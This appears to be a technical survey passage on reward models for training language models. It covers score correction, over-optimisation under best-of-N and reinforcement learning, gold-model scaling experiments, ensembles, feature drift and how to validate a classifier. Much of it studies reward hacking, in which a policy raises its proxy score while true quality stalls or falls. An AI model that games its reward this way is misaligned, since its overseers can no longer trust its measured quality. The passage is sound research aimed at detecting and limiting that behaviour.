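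| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork on Qwen3 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Fully removing the bias doubled the correlation for the Qwen-based model but eliminated most of it for the two Llama-based models. The Llama-based models' scores for stated confidence already contained useful information about correctness, which the correction removed along with the bias.

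A developer can check for such losses with two sets of pairs. In the first, the responses are equally good and differ only in the property suspected of being a shortcut, so a successful correction should bring their scores closer. In the second, that property differs for a good reason, as when a longer answer includes a necessary warning or an agreeing answer confirms a true statement. If accuracy falls on the second set, the correction is too strong or its direction includes part of what makes a response better.

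## What happens when a policy is optimised against the score

A reward model that ranks most held-out pairs correctly can still select poor responses when a system uses its score to choose which ones to keep. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour high-scoring responses, which include an unusually large share of those the reward model overrates. With further optimisation, the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

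### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 500 responses scores about 4.3 on average, but its expected quality is much lower. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes:

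expected quality = score · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the selected response has an expected quality of about 2.1, which is half its score, and the other half is error. Selection still helps, because under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected quality.

Quality can fall if some of the reward model's errors are rare but very large. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a serious fault, and the reward model scores these responses above all others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the fault hardly affects pairwise accuracy. But for 39% of prompts, a sample of 500 responses contains at least one, and best-of-500 always selects a faulty response for those prompts.

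Large errors are also likely outside the range of the training data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep raising the score at lengths where more text no longer improves the answer.

### Measuring the pressure

The usual measure of optimisation pressure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original.

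For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by N · u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 responses all have to score lower. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of this factor gives:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat.

| N | KL in nats |
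|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

In best-of-N sampling, once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. The same divergence doesn't represent the same optimisation pressure in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve responses and to over-optimise them.

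### The experiment with a gold model

Tracking true quality under heavy selection would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with six billion weights as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

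The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the initial improvement faster, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to N = 60,000.

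Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and over-optimised less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one. Proxies with similar loss on held-out pairs seemed to reach similar gold scores at N = 1,000, though the paper calls this evidence weak.

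A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team also tested the common safeguard of subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. The paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

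These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model, called the gold model. They don't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want, so they could miss errors that both models share.

### The same question with current models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion weights. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each with a head and fully fine-tuned. The number of training comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For the test, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score across the tested values of N.

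This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). Increasing M from 3,000 to 30,000 raises √(log M) by 0.38, but a further increase to 300,000 adds only 0.34, so matching the first gain would take more than another tenfold increase in data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

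The paper derives the formula from a simplified model in which every response has an independent quality with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the chance that a response in the training data is also a possible answer to the new prompt. With M = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the second term in the minimum is 5.3 nats, so raising N beyond about 550 can't raise the bound. More data can support more optimisation, but only logarithmically. A developer can't calculate a safe N this way, because p has no measurable counterpart in practice. The model also assumes that a comparison gives no information about the quality of other responses, so it leaves out generalisation through features.

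Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find the best N for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They also didn't train a policy or collect human labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, decline in similar ways.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Sun and colleagues built ten-model ensembles on stored vectors and confirmed earlier findings that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. They tested on 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Decision-tree models generally gained more from averaging than small neural networks did. The team attributes the gains to more conservative scoring, not to the benefits of a larger language model.

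How much an ensemble can help depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula for J models whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of models = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

For ten models, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
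| 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

If models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size is no better than two independent models. Heads on one frozen backbone probably have strongly correlated errors, because they all take the same vectors as input.

Using separate backbones doesn't make reward models' errors independent. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, averaging a panel of four reward models reduced error variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. If errors follow a bell curve, the paper's bound on the largest error among N responses is √(2v · log N), where v is the variance of the averaged error. This bound is the same for choosing from 500 responses with that panel as for choosing from about 63 with a single model. The panel may be somewhat better than this suggests, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned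 judge, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

Disagreement within an ensemble is also an unreliable warning of errors, because it reveals those that differ between members, which averaging already reduces, but not those that all members share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can't identify shared errors, so finding them requires outside evidence of quality.

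The pair also tested all combinations of five reward models on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem. Averaging all five greatly reduced how much the winning score overstated quality, but raised the share of correct selections by only 2.8 percentage points over a single model. The full ensemble chose a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. A very weak language model wrote the answers, so these figures may not apply to stronger policies.

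Even varied ensembles can fail as training continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a reward that averaged judgements from four language models of different families. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. Each judgement was the probability a model assigned to "Yes", rather than the output of a classifier head, and one of the four models was the policy itself.

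The related-work discussion in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of models with heads, in which ensembles of separate low-rank adapters were less prone to over-optimisation than ensembles of linear heads. This fits the formula, because adapters let the members' features differ as well as their heads.

### Regularised hidden states under optimisation

Yang and colleagues also tested GRM, their reward model with a text-prediction loss, under optimisation. A gold model with seven billion weights labelled 20,000 pairs. The team then trained proxies on these pairs, using backbones with two and seven billion weights. The policy, Gemma 2B, wrote up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 test prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5 nats.

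The gold scores of some proxies with standard training levelled off or fell beyond 4 nats (about 150 responses), while their proxy scores kept rising. GRM's gold score rose throughout. With the larger backbone, it gained about 1.5 points on the gold model's scale, compared with about 0.5 for the standard proxy. Ensembles of three reward models also helped, especially when the lowest of the three scores served as the reward, but less than GRM did.

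The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning, where the team trained the policy with PPO for one pass over 20,000 prompts. The gold score began to fall early in training with the standard proxies, but rose along with the proxy score with GRM. After the team randomly reversed 25% of the training labels, most other methods over-optimised more severely, while GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 without a significant decline.

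These curves are stronger evidence for GRM than its accuracy on fixed pairs, because they test it on responses selected using its own score. But they stop at 5 nats for best-of-N and one pass for PPO, so a later decline is still possible. The gold model was also a 7B Mistral model, like the larger proxy's backbone, so the two may share errors that don't show up in the gold score.

### Penalising unfamiliar hidden states

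Another approach lowers the score of responses whose hidden states differ from those the reward model knows. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures this distance from the responses of the policy before reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the reward becomes:

corrected score = score − η · √((h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v))

Here h is the response's hidden state, v and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the original responses' hidden states, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance between h and v, which is larger for a departure in a direction where the original hidden states varied little. For example, if their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between the two, moving 1 unit from v gives a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

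The penalty follows from uncertainty about the head's weights. If the weights are wrong by a vector Δ, the error in the score is Δ · h. Even if this error is small for typical responses, it can be large for responses that differ from them in directions where they hardly vary from one another.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a second network for a similar purpose in best-of-N. The network learns to predict the reward model's features, and a large prediction error marks a response as unfamiliar and lowers its score. In one example with 1,000 candidates, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first. The correction moved that answer to 996th place and moved the answer ranked 976th to first, but we can't tell from a single example how often the correction helps.

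Reinforcement learning often depends on a response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how large an error would reverse this sign. With a linear head w, the sign can change if the hidden states are wrong by:

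|advantage| / length of w

This quantity gives no more information than the size of the advantage, because w is the same for every response. It is more informative to measure how large an error in the head would reverse the advantage's sign. The smallest such change to w is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the response's hidden state and the group's average. If two responses have the same advantage, its sign is therefore less reliable for the one whose hidden state is farther from the average.

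All these methods rely on features that may themselves be wrong. An excellent response can be unfamiliar, and penalising it would discourage a real improvement. A false response can also have an ordinary hidden state, so its distance would not reveal the error.

### Feature drift

A distance penalty is meant to keep the policy's responses close to those the head was trained on. Without one, optimisation can steadily move them away, a process known as feature drift. The training pairs constrain the head only in directions where the paired responses differed.

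Suppose one number in the hidden state tracks emoji use, and no training response contained emojis. The head's weight on that number keeps its random starting value, say 0.3. If the policy begins to use emojis and the number rises by 10, the score rises by 3, although no annotator compared responses with and without emojis.

If the reward model has its own fixed backbone, the same text always produces the same hidden state, so the head's inputs drift only when the policy produces new kinds of responses. If the head uses the policy's own hidden states, training the policy also changes the vectors for responses that stay the same.

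### Updating the reward model with the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a method called R2M that keeps adjusting the reward model to the policy. It works as follows at each training step:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the system saves its last-layer hidden states for every token.
2. The reward model's backbone reads each response and produces its usual final hidden state.
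3. A small attention module uses that state to weight and combine the policy's hidden states into a second vector of the same size.
4. The head scores a weighted average of the two vectors. The second vector has no weight at the start of training and gains weight over time.
5. After updating the policy, the system treats each prompt's highest-scoring response as chosen and its lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains the attention module and the head on these pairs. The backbone stays frozen.

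The last step combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a second loss that spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt. It needs no new human labels and adds little computation.

The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group. The chat columns give the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark. The last column gives the unadjusted win rate for summaries of Reddit posts.

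| Reward during training | Chat, Qwen2.5 3B | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Fixed reward model | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Reward model with extra training beforehand | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the head updated | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 15.8 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M did best in every column. Updating the head alone helped chat a little but hurt summaries considerably, so the gains seem to depend on the policy's hidden states. Those states helped only once the attention module had been trained, and without updates R2M did worse than the fixed reward model. With random noise in place of the policy's states, R2M reached only 25.4% on chat with Llama. R2M's chat responses were shorter than those from the fixed reward model, which suggests length inflated its scores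 less.

The reward model also became more accurate. Its accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was 72.3% originally, about 69% with the untrained attention module added, and 77% to 79% after training. This is surprising because the labels came from the reward model's own scores. If it overrates a response enough to rank it first, R2M trains on that mistake as if it were a real preference. The improvement suggests that the highest- and lowest-scoring responses were usually far enough apart for the labels to be right, which may not remain true under stronger optimisation.

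The results show that R2M produced better policies within a fixed amount of training, but they don't establish that it prevents over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues report that R2M's reward rose higher and the policy moved further from its starting point, but they don't plot an independent measure of quality against that distance, as the gold-model experiments do. A rising reward is weak evidence because one of R2M's losses is designed to widen the gaps between scores. More generally, when a reward depends on the hidden states of the model being trained, training can raise the reward by changing those states without improving the model's behaviour.

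## Validating the classifier before and during use

A policy can raise its score while its responses get worse, so developers need evidence of quality that doesn't come from the score. The tests below are ordered from least to most work. Developers should revise a classifier that fails one test before running the next. The field has no agreed thresholds, so the last column gives reasonable judgements.

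| Test | What it shows | What it misses | Reasonable pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs with new prompts | Whether the head learned anything beyond simple rules | Shortcuts present throughout the dataset | Clearly more accurate than every simple baseline |
| Other datasets, rewordings and single edits | Dependence on one dataset, wording or shortcut | Faults nobody thought to test | Still clearly above the baselines, and harmless edits rarely change a ranking |
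| Calibration | Whether score gaps match real win rates | Poor ranking | Win rates match predictions within sampling error |
| Public benchmarks | Weak areas compared with other models | Fit with a particular policy | No serious weakness in an area that matters |
| Best-of-N on the policy's own responses | Whether the score picks better responses in use | Effects of longer optimisation | Better than random choice and the best free method |
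| Short training run with human review | Whether optimisation improves the policy | Failures that appear later | People prefer the new responses, and not only for their length |

### Held-out pairs and their margin of error

The developer first splits the data by prompt, so that all pairs for a prompt go to either training or testing. Splitting the pairs at random would reuse responses from training in the test. For example, if an annotator ranked nine responses to one prompt, a random split would put some of the 36 pairs on each side.

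Overlap between datasets causes the same problem. Li and colleagues searched for identical prompts and nearly identical images, and found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlapped with RLAIF-V, a public set of training pairs. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on those 326 pairs, while models that had never seen the data scored 60% to 64%. On the other 921 pairs, the fine-tuned models did no better than the others.

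A measured accuracy a on n independent pairs has a standard error of:

√(a(1 − a) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.4 points for 72% accuracy on 1,000 pairs. A 95% interval extends about twice as far, or 2.8 points in each direction, and halving its width takes four times as many pairs. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so the formula makes the interval too narrow for them. A bootstrap over prompts avoids this problem. The developer repeatedly draws a random sample of prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculates accuracy on all their pairs. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

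A comparison of two classifiers should test both on the same pairs, because then only the pairs on which they disagree affect the result. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, only classifier A is right on 60 and only classifier B is right on 40. A's accuracy is then 2.0 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.0, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 4 points. Testing the classifiers on two separate samples of 1,000 pairs would give an interval twice as wide.

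### What the accuracy has to beat

Random guessing picks the preferred response in 50% of pairs, but simple rules often do better. The developer should fit two baseline models to the same training pairs, one using only response length and the other using only counts of individual words, and test them on the same held-out pairs. If the classifier beats them by no more than the margin of error, the hidden states have not measurably improved accuracy.

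The untrained backbone is a harder baseline to beat. One way to use it is to choose the response to which it assigns the higher log probability. On VL-RewardBench, this method scored between 52.5% and 56.9% with the three smaller backbones that Li and colleagues used, while their trained heads scored between 66.9% and 68.2%. Asking the backbone to compare the responses in words is usually a stronger test, and their largest backbone scored higher than its own head this way. A head that scores below its backbone may still be worth using because it takes much less compute to run, but the developer should then justify it by the compute it saves.

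Agreement between annotators gives an upper reference point for accuracy. If labelers make errors 16% of the time, as estimated for the InstructGPT labelers, a perfect classifier would match about 84% of their labels. A classifier with 72% accuracy therefore has room to improve. Accuracy well above 84% would be a reason to check for leaked test data, or for a bias that the annotators share and the classifier has learned.

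### When accuracy carries over to another dataset

Held-out pairs from the training dataset contain the same shortcuts as the training pairs, so the next test uses pairs from another source. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied why some training sets produce heads that do better on such pairs. They trained linear heads on frozen vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested every head on the same UltraFeedback pairs. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had relabelled the test pairs so that all the heads were scored against one standard.

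| Training pairs | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

A wide margin can absorb a moderate error without changing the ranking. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences found among the test responses. For a linear head, it is the smallest value that any direction v gives to this ratio:

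average of (v · d)² over the training pairs / variance of v · h among test responses to the same prompt

Here d is a training pair's difference vector and h is a test response's hidden state. Suppose the hidden state encodes only answer quality and length, which vary independently. The two responses in a training pair typically differ by 1 in quality but only 0.1 in length, while test responses have a standard deviation of 1 in both. The ratio of squared training difference to test variance is therefore 1 for quality and 0.01 for length, so connectivity is 0.01. If the head's weight on length is off by 1, the score gaps within training pairs change by only about 0.1, so the error may not show up in the training data, but test scores change by about 1.

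Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that combines the two quantities. For any gap size k:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true gap is at least k) − C / (k² · connectivity)

C shrinks as the number of training pairs grows, but its value is unknown in practice, so we can use the bound to understand what helps but not to predict the classifier's accuracy.

The results broadly fit this account. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety and have low connectivity to UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. SHP has the smallest margin but the highest connectivity, and its head scored about four points higher than the safety datasets' heads. UltraFeedback's own training pairs have the largest margin and fairly high connectivity. But four datasets are few for testing an explanation that uses two quantities. PKU-SafeRLHF is lower than HH-RLHF on both, but its head is slightly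 more accurate, although the difference is within the margin of error. The reward model that supplied the labels also has a Llama backbone, which may have made its preferences easier to predict from Llama vectors.

Connectivity can be calculated without preference labels for the test responses, so a developer can compare several possible training sets against unlabelled responses from the intended policy before paying for annotation. In the paper's simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, so it is better for ruling out a training set than for approving one. Connectivity fell when rejected responses were either extremely easy or extremely hard to tell from good ones.

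The three heads trained on other datasets scored 4 to 8 points below the one trained on UltraFeedback. There is reason to discard a classifier if its score on new data falls to the level of the length-only model, but not if it loses 4 to 8 points and remains well above its baselines.

### Rewordings and single edits

Paraphrases and translations test whether the ranking depends on wording. Some loss of accuracy is normal. The heads that Razin and colleagues trained on chat data lost 6.5 points on paraphrases. Someone should check a sample of the rewritten texts, because if a paraphrase changes the meaning, a correct change in ranking can be counted as an error. The developer should also count how many rankings change, because accuracy can stay the same if the rewording corrects as many rankings as it spoils.

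Pairs that differ in only one property are the most direct test for a suspected shortcut. Every set should include pairs that vary length, hedging or agreement with the user, and a one-word value test is worth adding if the developer has not yet chosen a backbone. To test for factual errors, the developer needs some edits that make a statement false and others that change the wording but keep it true.

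Li and colleagues tested several scorers on image captions. Every scorer ranked the original caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but the same scores didn't help to find the most truthful of 16 different captions. The planted error typically changed the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a group of 16, so other differences between captions could easily outweigh it.

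The scorers differed on edits that preserved the truth. A scorer that responds only to truth should score the original higher about half the time. The head on the two-billion-weight backbone did so 51% of the time. The head on the eight-billion-weight backbone did so only 29% of the time, so it was responding to something other than truth in the edited texts. The untrained backbone's log probability was higher for the original 91% of the time, so part of its success with planted errors probably came from favouring unedited text.

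### Do pairs scored at 80% win 80% of the time?

A head gives a probability as well as a ranking. Among pairs where the formula gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance, annotators should pick that response about 80% of the time. To check this, the developer groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often annotators picked the higher-scoring response. In a group of 200 pairs predicted at 80%, any rate between about 74% and 86% is consistent with good calibration.

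If the classifier predicts an 80% win rate for a group of pairs but the actual rate is only 70%, it is overconfident. A probability of 80% corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 and a probability of 70% to a gap of 0.85, so dividing the gaps by about 1.6 would correct this group. Developers usually choose one divisor for all pairs, called a temperature, and check it on pairs they didn't use to choose it. Dividing all scores by the same temperature leaves best-of-N choices unchanged.

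Calibration matters when a decision depends on the size of the gap between two responses' scores, for example when close pairs go to a person or a slower judge. It is a poor measure of ranking ability, because a classifier that gave every pair 50% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which response is better.

A temperature can't fix the problem when the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 when the preferences fitted the formula and 0.066 when they didn't. The formula suits data in which the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt arise independently. If one response is an edited copy of the other, as in many planted-error datasets, a developer should be more cautious about reading the score gap as a probability.

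Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that calibration error mixes two faults, ranking pairs wrongly and misjudging how strong a preference is. They propose a measure of strength alone, the Pearson distance correlation:

PDC = correlation between |u(x) − u(x′)| and |r(x) − r(x′)|

Here u is a response's true value and r is its learned score. If the true gaps in three pairs are 1, 2 and 3 and the learned gaps are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, even though the learned gaps are twice the true ones. The correlation would also be 1 if the classifier ranked all three pairs in the wrong order, so it is useful only alongside accuracy.

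Real datasets don't contain true values, so a developer needs a substitute. One option is to have several people judge each pair and check whether the classifier's scores differ more for unanimous pairs than for divided ones. Another is to use response time, because people often choose faster when their preference is strong. However, Kaufmann and colleagues warn that some people are generally faster than others, so it is safer to compare times within one annotator's work than across annotators.

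### RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks let a developer compare a classifier with published models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users, and checked that none appeared in twenty widely used tests of language models. In five of the six domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three others, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

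| Domain | Prompts | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Preferring a response that two language models judged accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Preferring a response that meets a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Preferring a correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Preferring the right choice between helping and refusing |
| Focus | 495 | Preferring an answer to the actual prompt over answers to a slightly altered one |
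| Ties | 102 | Treating several correct answers alike and preferring them to wrong ones |

The Ties domain also tests the size of score gaps. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model scores every correct color above every wrong answer. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Otherwise, training would push a policy toward the highest-scoring color more strongly than toward answering correctly.

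The final score weights each domain equally, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. For a model that scores in the low 80s, the sampling error is about two points in either direction overall and about seven points on precise instructions, so small differences in rank mean little. The best model in the paper's table, a Skywork reward model with a head on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

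A judge's setup may also affect its score. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods for each generative judge and reported the better result, which was 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues list 67.8 for the same model.

To see whether the benchmark predicts results in use, the team scored 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection. One policy generated the candidates for seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on these tests, which makes the benchmark a good first filter for best-of-N. But the models ranged from poor to excellent, and a high correlation over such a wide range doesn't show that benchmark scores can identify the better of two good models.

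### RMGAP

Most questions in RewardBench 2 have the same right answer for every user. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adjusts when users want different things. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying the formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that response the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether the reward model's ranking stays the same when only the wording changes.

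The best of the 24 models picked the right response 49.27% of the time, against 25% by chance. That figure belongs to a generative judge with 235 billion weights, and a head on a model with eight billion weights practically equalled it:

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 8B (head) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
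| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, scoring each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The drop from 70% on pairs to 49% on groups of four is partly expected, because the right response has to beat three others instead of one. If the three comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give only 34% on groups of four. A developer who plans to use best-of-N should measure accuracy on groups as well as on pairs.

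The last column is a strict measure, since even two unsuitable responses changing places counts as a failure. The head and the large judge choose equally well, but rewording the request changes the judge's ranking far more often than the head's.

Language models generated nearly all the text in RMGAP, and the differences it tests are stylistic. Zhou and Li also didn't check whether a high score leads to a better policy. A classifier meant for one product with one house style could do badly on RMGAP and still be suitable.

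### Why a good benchmark score may not produce a good policy

Reward model benchmarks predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well than those of best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, near the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Some top-scoring reward models helped much less because their backbones came from a different line of models than the policy, or their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. The team therefore recommends copying a strong reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model.

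Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) found an even weaker relationship. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and measured the policies' improvement with a separate reward model. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts. RewardBench 2 scores predicted improvement markedly less well.

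Their theory offers a reason. In a simple case, reinforcement learning changes a response's log weight in the policy at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.244. The mediocre answer's log weight grows at a rate of 0.39 × 0.356, or about 0.139, while the excellent answer's grows at 0.01 × 0.756, or less than 0.008. The policy may then settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's log weight would grow. Pairwise accuracy would count that error in full, even though the error speeds up learning.

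Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure so that a wrong ranking does not count as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average for that prompt, because training is unlikely to favour them. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

A reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative judges with similar scores on three benchmarks. When each supplied the reward for training the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's quality kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. *Personalized RewardBench* reports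 a much higher correlation with best-of-N and reinforcement learning results than other benchmarks have, which suggests that a test close to the intended use can predict those results better.

### Best-of-N on the policy's own responses

The next test uses the classifier as intended, on responses from the policy it will be used with. The policy generates perhaps 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, and the classifier picks one for each prompt. Its choice is then compared with alternatives on an independent measure of quality. The alternatives should include a random response, the policy's single most probable response, the shortest response, the one with the highest log probability and, for questions with a definite answer, the most common answer. The response that scores highest on the independent measure sets the upper limit.

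Li and colleagues made this comparison for linear heads on frozen backbones, and their results show that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to how a classifier will perform in use. They trained two heads on different planted errors. The heads nearly tied on Multimodal RewardBench, but the one trained on errors that were easy for CLIP to detect was 6.4 points better at judging hallucination. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap that large on 749 pairs. With a larger backbone, the hallucination gap was 4.4 points. The other head was better at judging reasoning, but that result is less certain because it comes from only 317 pairs.

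Benchmark rank didn't predict usefulness for selection either. On 500 difficult questions about photographs, the team chose among 16 answers from a generator with eight billion weights:

| Method of selection | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 64.8% |
| Most common answer | 66.8% |
| Head on the 8B backbone | 74.0% |
| Untrained backbone's log probability | 76.0% |
| Head on the 2B backbone | 77.6% |
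| Perfect choice | 88.4% |

The smaller head did better than the larger one, despite scoring lower on VL-RewardBench. Neither had a clear advantage over the log probability, which needs no training. Without that baseline, the heads would have looked successful. On two standard sets of questions, where the generator's most common answer was more often right, choosing that answer beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

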